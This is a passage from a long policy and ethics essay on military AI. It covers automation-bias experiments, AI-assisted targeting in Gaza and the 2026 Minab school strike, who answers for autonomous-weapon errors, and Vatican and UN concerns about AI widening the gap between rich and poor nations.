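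There is moderate evidence that people approve of force more readily when their own troops are safe, and weaker evidence that governments use more of it as a result. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from that of keeping troops safe, which piloted drones already do. Autonomy would increase the use of force mainly by removing the need for a pilot for each drone, which would let an army attack far more often. It might also make killing feel more remote. According to a piece in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the effect on violence would depend largely on how responsible people felt for the destruction after they launched the weapons.

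### What further evidence could settle

Researchers could settle much of the dispute about accuracy. They could show soldiers, drone crews and software the same recorded scenes, including scenes of surrender and of civilians who look like fighters, and compare the errors. Tests on a range with decoys and jamming would come closer to war. Armies would then have to let independent investigators count civilian deaths from each kind of strike in comparable places. Armies would also need to record the strikes that people or machines rejected, since a weapon can look accurate because commanders use it only on easy targets.

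The effect on the threshold is harder to measure, because governments do not acquire weapons at random. Researchers could run wargames with real officials, giving some teams autonomous weapons and others piloted drones, to see whether the first group attacked sooner. Over many years, they could also compare countries that adopted the weapons with similar countries that did not, and check whether the new strikes replaced other attacks or added to them. If total deaths fell, Leo's argument from last resort would be much weaker.

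Heyns's objection would lose none of its force if the machine made fewer mistakes. He and Heller could agree on every figure in the invented table and still disagree about the second row, because they differ over whether a person has a claim to have someone consider their death, and how much that claim weighs against three lives. Argument can still challenge both positions. Heyns has to explain why a naval mine is acceptable, if he thinks it is, and Heller has to say whether he would let a court draw lots if that convicted fewer innocent people.

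## Human approval in practice and responsibility for errors

If people are owed human consideration before they are killed, an officer's approval provides it only if the officer has considered the case. The Church, the Red Cross and the Pentagon all say that people remain responsible, and all base that responsibility on some human act, such as approving a target or launching a weapon. Experiments and recent wars offer some evidence on whether such acts give anyone control.

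### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants practised on five pictures, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten harder ones. After most answers, an adviser offered an opinion and participants could change their answers. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

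Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so more switching does not necessarily mean more bias. Participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

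Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, addressed some of these problems by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they looked at cases where the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen this from the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often if the instructions said that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

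Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took part three years after the civilians. No real lives were at stake, and no commander was waiting for an answer. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

In both groups, participants failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure does not show how much was due to distrust of AI and how much to participants' confidence in their own answers. Ignoring a machine that is right can also kill people, as it did in 1988 when the crew of the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

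Two features of the design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in war. Participants judged each picture before they heard the advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the software's recommendation first. The advice was also often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate. Officers may therefore check targeting software less carefully as it improves, because someone who has seen 200 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely.

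Expertise seems to reduce automation bias in other fields too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts doing their own kind of work. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. So trained people can often resist bad advice if they have the time and means to check it.

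### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has used two decision-support programs in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because people approve the strikes.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published six intelligence officers' accounts in *+972 Magazine*. The officers said that early in the war the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although not everyone on it became the target of a strike.

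The army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute the problems to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. No outsider seems to have examined the army's logs, so the review times remain in dispute.

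Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, their explanation does not establish that anyone controlled the individual strikes. A commander who sets the software's confidence threshold has made a serious decision and should answer for it. But Heyns and Leo XIV both ask that someone consider the particular man in the house, and a decision that covers thousands of people at once does not show that anyone did.

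### The school at Minab

The United States has used decision-support software on a large scale in its war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Before the war, 20 people using Maven in an army corps had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

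On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

Bloomberg has since interviewed more than two dozen current and former US officials, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarizes in detail what they said. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 a wall separated it from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military when the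 Trump administration ordered the attack. Maven received the site with that label, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn staff to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency".

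In Bloomberg's account, people assumed nothing was wrong because there was no alert, which is the error of omission that the West Point experiment could not test. In CNN's, they dismissed a correct alert. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the process. In either case, nobody compared the target with a recent picture before it was approved.

Nothing public shows that AI chose the Minab school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when. Early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes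 that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part.

Former military officials told Semafor that people were at fault for giving Maven old data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Reading the same screen more carefully might therefore not have saved the children. Someone had to look for evidence beyond the screen, and few people had that job. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to.

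In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in the AI-assisted Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, and if so, having a human in the loop did not protect the school.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its own inquiry. In mid-October it planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Until the report is out, the evidence about AI's role comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have their own conduct to defend.

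Palantir has since added a function that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could catch another outdated label, but they could also lead people to believe that the software will catch whatever they overlook.

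### Drones and missiles that act after the operator lets go

In Ukraine, software can finish a drone's attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. The main difficulty there arises after a person has made a real choice. The military benefit is large. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with such guidance at 70 to 80 per cent, against 10 to 20 per cent under manual control.

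Such drones are not autonomous weapons, because the operator has seen the particular vehicle and decided to destroy it, which is more than an officer with a long target list may have done. But the decision can go out of date, and it becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies after losing contact. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. If the crew climb out with their hands up in that time, nobody can stop the attack.

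Some drones, such as Russia's V2U, reportedly choose their own targets, but Anews notes that public information often does not show how far people took part in a given attack. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

The evidence is better for the American Patriot air-defence system, which can fire by itself under human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system, made worse by a habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. The crews could have intervened, but their organisation had taught them to expect they would not need to.

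### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Someone has to answer for a wrongful strike. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such strikes by some autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime.

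Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. They are if they were careless, but if they warned the army that the system would sometimes attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. The system may also have learned from experience and made a choice its programmers could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them for that choice to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

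Officers already answer for shells that miss, so the commander who ordered the mission seems a better candidate for responsibility. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, picks its own target, and Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to hold the commander responsible for the weapon's choices as they depend more on its own reasoning and less on its orders.

The machine is the only remaining candidate for responsibility. Sparrow thinks that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and he doubts that anything people did to a machine would punish it unless it could suffer. He concludes that nobody is responsible. Since he also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he thinks it would be wrong to use such weapons.

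Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is independent enough to relieve people of responsibility, but not enough to bear any itself. He compares such a machine to a child soldier. Few weapons in service fit this description. If a Harpy hits the wrong radar, investigators can ask who compiled its signature library and who chose the area it searched. The argument is strongest against weapons that keep learning after launch.

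The usual reply is that a commander can be blamed for launching an unpredictable weapon. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that officers and civilian leaders share responsibility for autonomous weapons, because they decide what the weapons may do and where. This seems right about blame, since someone who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is not excused by not knowing whom it would hit.

Holding a commander criminally responsible for a machine's errors can be difficult. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly with an unlawful attack, but the International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, so a commander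 who launched a weapon carelessly might go unpunished.

States can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under a rule that dates from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and owes compensation if they break the laws of war. The rule applies equally to strikes made with a rifle, with a munition or on the advice of software. It would close much of the responsibility gap Sparrow describes if states obeyed it, although compensation may not satisfy a family who want to know who killed their relative.

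No one has publicly answered for the Minab school strike, even though it involved no autonomous weapon and no machine that made an inexplicable choice. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but the mission's findings are not binding. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a commentary from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that the failure to take precautions appears so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny at least accepting the risk to civilians. Yet the American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court. A ban on autonomous weapons would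 not remove the obstacles to accountability in this case, which are secrecy and a lack of political will.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which blame falls on an operator who had little real power. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

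A civilian case shows how this can happen. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against such inattention.

An officer who approves targets could be in a worse position. Suppose the officer has 20 seconds for each suspected launcher lorry, sees only a label and a score, and knows that superiors expect 100 approvals by noon. If one lorry belongs to a farmer, the officer's name is on the approval. The manufacturer and the general who set the pace can both point out that a human made the decision. An army that punishes a junior officer, and never makes anyone senior explain the failure, could produce both the lack of responsibility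 that Sparrow fears and the misplaced responsibility that Elish fears.

### What would make approval real

The time available to review each target depends largely on how many officers are assigned. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which 21 officers could do in one eight-hour shift. Twenty-one is a small number for a military that employs more than two million people. The United States could have taken the time to review them, since it chose when to attack Iran. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding under attack.

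Officers also need information that the software has not interpreted. A reviewer who sees a picture and its date can notice that it is seven years old, as the imagery for Minab reportedly was. Software could also ask officers for their own classification before showing its recommendation, as both aircraft experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people verify results independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

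Authority to refuse means that an officer can reject a target without asking a superior or missing a quota. Outsiders could look at how often officers use this authority. If a unit has approved 500 recommendations in a row, either the software is extraordinarily accurate or nobody is checking the recommendations. Airports test their screeners more directly, with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Armies could test officers in a similar way during exercises by putting schools and clinics on the target list.

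The West Point results give some reason to think training works, although officers may not apply what they learned in a classroom when a commander demands speed. Investigators could use the kind of logs the Holy See wants to check whether the other conditions held. The logs could also serve as evidence to convict a careless officer or clear one who never had a chance to catch the error.

| Condition | Holy See | United States |
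|---|---|---|
| Time | Speed must not be the supreme criterion; supervision too slow to intervene is not control | No minimum; Hegseth's January memorandum treats moving too slowly as the greater risk |
| Information | Whoever authorises force must consider the context, the system's limits and foreseeable consequences | Operators of autonomous weapons need controls they can readily understand |
| Authority to refuse | A real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse force | A general duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders |
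| Training | Control must be conscious and responsible, with no detailed standard | The 2023 political declaration calls for training that reduces automation bias |
| Logs | Documented roles, system records and operational logs | Autonomous weapons need data and methods that investigators can audit |

The Holy See covers most of these conditions, and the encyclical's demand for traceability supports the last one. But the Holy See gives no figures or tests that an inspector could apply. American policy is more specific about testing and training. Its main weakness is that Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision-support software, the kind that helped put the Minab school on a target list.

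A rule that required only a human signature would therefore disappoint everyone who wants people in charge. An army could comply by having an officer press a button every 20 seconds. The Church and the humanitarian organisations would have the rule they asked for, but nobody would necessarily have considered the people about to die. Commanders would be disappointed too, because they keep an officer in the process partly to catch mistakes, and an officer working at that speed would catch very few.

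## AI and the gap between rich and poor nations

Software that recognises military targets learns from images people have labelled by hand. When Google worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the system later used in Iran, gig workers on an online platform marked objects in images for it. The Intercept reported in 2019 that some earned as little as a dollar an hour, apparently without knowing what the work was for. Leo XIV also objects that poor countries supply AI with cheap labour, minerals and data while richer ones keep the profits and control.

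### Goods meant for everyone

Catholic teaching holds that God gave the goods of the earth to the whole human race. People may own property, but they must use it in a way that also benefits others. Theologians call this principle the universal destination of goods and first applied it to goods such as land and food. John Paul II wrote in 1991 that know-how, technology and skill had become a form of ownership no less important than land. Leo applies the principle to AI in the earlier chapters of *Magnifica Humanitas*. A company can presumably still charge for its software, as a farmer charges for grain, but on this view it cannot ignore the exclusion of poor countries.

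Leo's later complaints are more specific. In paragraph 172 he describes debt as a form of dependence. In paragraph 173 he discusses the badly paid people who label data and the extraction of minerals for electronics. In paragraph 178 he calls taking health and genetic data from weak regions a new colonialism. In paragraph 204 he argues that military budgets deprive the poorest people of services.

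The Vatican departments had raised some of these issues in *Antiqua et Nova*. They thought AI could improve agriculture, education and nations' standard of living, but quoted Pope Francis's view that digital technologies had so far increased inequality in both wealth and political influence. They also worried that a few large companies would keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it.

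At a United Nations meeting on AI and human development on 23 September 2026, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, warned that those with the most technical and economic resources could impose their own view of reality on everyone else, according to RIIAL's *Parolin*. He praised progress in medicine and farming, and defended slower adoption of AI as responsible care for people. The same day, at an event for the fortieth anniversary of the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development, he called development both a right and a duty and asked that states have access to the money, technology and trained people they need. In his General Assembly speech that month, reported in Sky TG24's *AI, Parolin all'Onu* (2026), he called for an international framework to contain the technological arms race.

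### Labellers and miners

The best-known case of data labelling comes from Kenya. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Nairobi took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could teach its software to recognise such content. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. Some of the workers said the texts had traumatised them.

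The wages were ordinary by local standards. *Time* gave the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi as $1.52 an hour, and many Kenyans work informally for less. In 2021, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a randomised trial of Sama's recruitment. People chosen at random for training and a job referral were later more likely to have work, and earned more, than people who got neither. This is good support for the claim that data work can pay better than the alternatives, though one company's programme may not represent the industry. Such jobs can also be insecure. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its Kenyan workers with little warning.

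Leo could accept all of this and still call the arrangement unjust. Most people think a boatman behaves badly if he demands a drowning man's life savings before rescuing him, even though the man ends up better off. The Kenyan workers received between a tenth and a sixth of what OpenAI paid for their time. These figures show how little bargaining power the workers had, but not what a fair share would be, because some of the rest covered offices, managers and counselling.

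The complaint about minerals is accurate about the mines, but AI's link to them is much less certain. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and a large part of its tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. Since 2024 the M23 rebels have held the tantalum mines around Rubaya, and UN investigators estimated that they raised at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. But most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for phones and electric cars, and nearly all electronics contain tantalum. Nobody seems to have measured AI's share of the demand, though closing every data centre would probably make little difference to the miners at Rubaya.

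### Health data

Poor countries have good reason to suspect that others will profit from their medical information. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. States spent four years negotiating rules under which countries that share flu samples get some of the resulting vaccines. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a health-aid agreement with the United States after a consumer group objected that it put patients' privacy at risk. Kenya depended on the aid, so its government could not easily refuse the terms.

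For genetic data, though, the larger problem may be that researchers collect too little from poor countries. *A Roadmap to Increase Diversity in Genomic Studies* (Fatumo et al., 2022) reports that about 86 per cent of participants in studies linking genes to disease had European ancestry, while about 1 per cent had African ancestry. Software trained on such data will tend to predict disease less accurately in Africans. If a government responded to Leo's warning by refusing to share any data, it could therefore leave its own patients worse off. It would do better to negotiate who controls the data, who may sell products based on them and what patients receive in return.

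"Colonialism" also fits data less well than land. A farmer lost his land when a colonist took it, but a hospital that hands over a copy of its records still has the originals. The wrong must therefore be something else, such as taking the copy without consent or keeping all the profit. The Jesuit Owuamanam (2026), who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, further objects that a biometric database can reduce a refugee to a piece of data even when it helps deliver food. He draws on African traditions that see people as formed by their relationships. On his account, better terms would not be enough if the system still ignored refugees' families and communities.

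### Debt and arms budgets

The figures on debt strongly support Leo. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calculated in *A World of Debt* (2025) that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or on education. AI did not cause those debts, but they limit people's access to it, because a government that has to pay its creditors first has less to spend on the power lines and schools that most of its citizens need before they can use AI.

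Whether military budgets take money from the poor depends on the government. In February 2025, for example, Britain's prime minister announced that aid would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for higher defence spending. Masako Ikegami and Zijian Wang (2023) found that, across 116 countries, health spending tended to fall when military spending rose, especially in poorer countries. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of military spending from that of a war or recession that changed both military and health budgets.

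The Holy See's envoy, Archbishop El Kassis, told the UN that arms use up resources meant for human development, according to Do Rzeczy's *Watykan domaga się rozbrojenia państw*. Parolin also warned against using self-defence as a pretext for massive rearmament, Adibuah (2026) reports in *Cardeal do Vaticano defende desarmamento na ONU e critica corrida armamentista*. This warning leaves open how much a threatened country may spend. Military spending that looks wasteful in peacetime may save clinics as well as soldiers if it deters an invasion, and cheap autonomous weapons could make defence less expensive.

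### Is the gap growing?

In a statement to the UN on 13 July, the Holy See Mission (2026) spoke of increasing inequalities between and within countries. Inequality has increased within many countries, but the longer record mostly shows it falling between them. The *World Inequality Report 2022* put the average income of the richest tenth of countries at about 50 times that of the poorest half around 2000, and a little under 40 times two decades later. Much of this narrowing came from growth in China and India.

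The Holy See has better evidence for recent years. In 2024 the World Bank found that half of the 75 poorest countries were falling further behind the wealthiest economies, which it said was happening for the first time this century. *Vatikan hinterfragt Erfolg bei Armutsbekämpfung*, a September 2026 article on the German church site weltkirche.de, reports that the Vatican thinks some of the claimed progress against poverty comes from favourable ways of calculating it. The number of people counted as poor depends heavily on the poverty line. When the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025 and adopted new price data, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by about 125 million. But extreme poverty has fallen greatly since 1990 on either line.

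Most of that happened before people began using chatbots, so economists have to predict AI's effects from models and from measures of who is ready to use the technology. The most relevant model is in the International Monetary Fund's *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues. It simulates world trade and investment using estimates of how much of each country's economy consists of work that AI could affect, how well prepared the country is and how easily it can get the necessary chips and data. In some results, the growth gains in advanced economies were more than double those in low-income countries. Better preparation narrowed the difference but was unlikely to remove it.

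Poor countries can gain from AI and still fall further behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI adds 4 per cent to incomes of $50,000 in a rich country and 2 per cent to incomes of $1,000 in a poor one. Incomes rise by $2,000 in the rich country and $20 in the poor one, and the rich country's income goes from 50 to about 51 times the poor one's.

An earlier IMF paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020) by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, models how intelligent machines that replace workers could reduce a poor country's output for a time. In the model, investors put their money where the machines earn most, which is in rich countries with high wages, so less reaches poor ones. The goods and services that poor countries make with cheap labour also lose value. This result depends on machines mostly replacing workers. Poor countries fare better if machines mainly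 help workers do more.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* estimates that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's corporate research spending, though that covers all research and not just AI. UNCTAD also ranks 170 countries on their readiness for new technologies, using data on internet access, skills, research, industry and finance. India ranks 36th, well above what its average income would predict, so income alone does not determine a country's rank.

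The UN Development Programme reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific. The study argues that AI could end decades of catch-up by poorer countries, because countries with good networks, skilled workers and capable governments will gain first and then build on their lead. It also expects large benefits, including about two percentage points of extra annual growth in the region. The study mostly brings together existing data and research, and it gives a plausible account of how divergence could happen, but it is not a forecast.

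### Who has the computers and who uses AI

Computing capacity is far more concentrated than income. For *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu (2025) examined the services of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies to see where they kept chips suited to AI. Only about one country in six hosted any. The method misses government supercomputers and private data centres, so the true number is somewhat higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its sample of AI clusters and China 15 per cent, though the sample covered only a fraction of the world's total.

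A firm in Accra can rent chips in Ireland, so a country without data centres can still use AI, but it doesn't control the supply. In January 2025 the American government published a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import. It withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect, but governments had seen how easily Washington could impose such a cap.

The last row of the table suggests that differences in use are smaller than differences in computing power. The first two rows come from 2024 IMF research, the third from International Telecommunication Union figures for 2025, and the last from Microsoft estimates for the second half of 2025.

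| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jobs that AI could affect | 60% (advanced economies) | 26% (low-income countries) |
| IMF index of preparedness for AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 (advanced economies) | 0.32 (low-income countries) |
| People online | 94% (high-income countries) | 23% (low-income countries) |
| Working-age people who use AI | 24.7% ("Global North") | 14.1% ("Global South") |

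Microsoft based its figures on activity on its own products, adjusted for people who use other devices or have no internet. It announced a widening divide because the difference in use between the richer and poorer groups grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. But the gap hardly changed in proportion, since use in the richer group was about 1.75 times use in the poorer group in both periods. The "Global South" in these figures also includes middle-income countries with good networks. Anthropic looked only at users of its own model, Claude, in 2025 and found that Nigerians used it about a fifth as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict.

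### How poorer countries might catch up

The price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Some companies also publish models that anyone may download and run. A poor country can adapt one of these without paying for the research behind it, much as Kenyans took to mobile phones without first building a landline network. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot whose makers publish their models in this way, two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

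History also counts against the Vatican departments' fear that a few companies will keep nearly all the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the benefits of their innovations since 1948, while customers got most of the rest through lower prices. But Nordhaus studied only the United States, where most of those customers lived, and AI companies may have more power over their customers than earlier innovators did.

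Field experiments have had mixed results. In Edo State in Nigeria, the World Bank tested an after-school programme in which pupils practised English with a chatbot, guided by a teacher. After six weeks they did clearly better than pupils who had not taken part, but those pupils had received no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the teachers and the additional hours. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on business results. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, but those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems and followed generic advice.

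Free software is also of little use to the three-quarters of people in low-income countries who are offline. The evidence therefore supports a warning that AI could widen the gap, especially for the poorest countries, but not the claim that it already has. Middle-income countries such as India have a fair chance of gaining ground.

### Claims that no figure decides

If the IMF is right that both groups gain but the rich gain more, someone who cares only about how poor people live would welcome the outcome, but someone who values equality for its own sake might not. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Francis's view that technology which fails to improve life for all humanity and instead worsens inequality "can never count as true progress". This does not clearly condemn a technology that makes everyone richer and some people much richer still. The principle that goods are meant for everyone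 is more demanding, because it concerns what the owners of AI owe others as well as whether those others have gained.

Parolin's fear that the rich will impose their own view of reality can partly be tested against evidence. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared a GPT model's answers to an international values survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The less a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's. The study shows that the model is biased, but not that users in those countries adopt its opinions. It is a moral question whether adopting them would be wrong or whether cultures should be free to borrow from one another in this way. Owuamanam reads the encyclical as raising the question of whose values AI should follow, and he wants the answer to draw on African, Asian and Indigenous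 American traditions.

### Who builds autonomous weapons, and who faces them

In an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Owuamanam mainly argues that small advantages in the speed and lethality of autonomous weapons compound, so countries that cannot build them fall further behind. He notes that the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025, and that a handful of companies in those countries decide what to build. He also cites $146 billion of investment in autonomous-weapons start-ups in the first five months of 2026, though that figure seems high enough to include defence technology in general.

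He then raises the worry that war becomes easier for a side that risks no soldiers, and adds that the other side still loses people and cannot respond with similar weapons. African countries buy their arms from the states that build these systems, and he reports that delegations from the Global South expect others to test AI weapons on their people. He compares the situation with the First Matabele War of 1893, when British colonial forces used Maxim machine guns against Ndebele warriors armed largely with spears. He calls the future he fears a "re-colonization of force".

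The comparison with the Maxim gun is powerful, but in some colonial wars both sides had modern weapons. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with modern rifles and artillery, some of it bought from Europeans, destroyed an Italian army at Adwa and kept Ethiopia independent. The Ndebele, by contrast, suffered because only their opponents had the new weapons. That could be an argument for keeping new weapons from everyone or for letting more countries have them.

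His example of a first autonomous attack on people is weaker than he suggests. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. They did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone, and its manufacturer said an operator has to approve attacks. The case is still relevant to who builds these weapons, because Turkey is not one of the three large spenders. Iran and Israel also make loitering munitions, and Turkey, Iran and Israel all export drones.

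Poor people also face these weapons from their own governments. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone under human control mistakenly struck a religious gathering in Tudun Biri, a village in the north of the country, and killed at least 85 people. If autonomous drones come to Nigeria, the most likely buyer is the government, which would most likely use them in the rural districts where it fights bandits and insurgents. Owuamanam may well be right about who will suffer most, but the weapons would often be used by a government against its own villagers.

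### Cheap drones for weaker states

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons can help weaker countries. A country that cannot afford fighter jets or train hundreds of pilots may be able to buy thousands of small drones, and software can steer them when a stronger enemy jams their radio signals. Drones can also cost far less than the weapons used to stop them. American warships in the Red Sea fired missiles that cost about $2 million each at Houthi drones that cost, by most estimates, between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars. A small state could exploit the same price difference against an invading fleet, and Ukraine has already used cheap drones to hold off a larger army.

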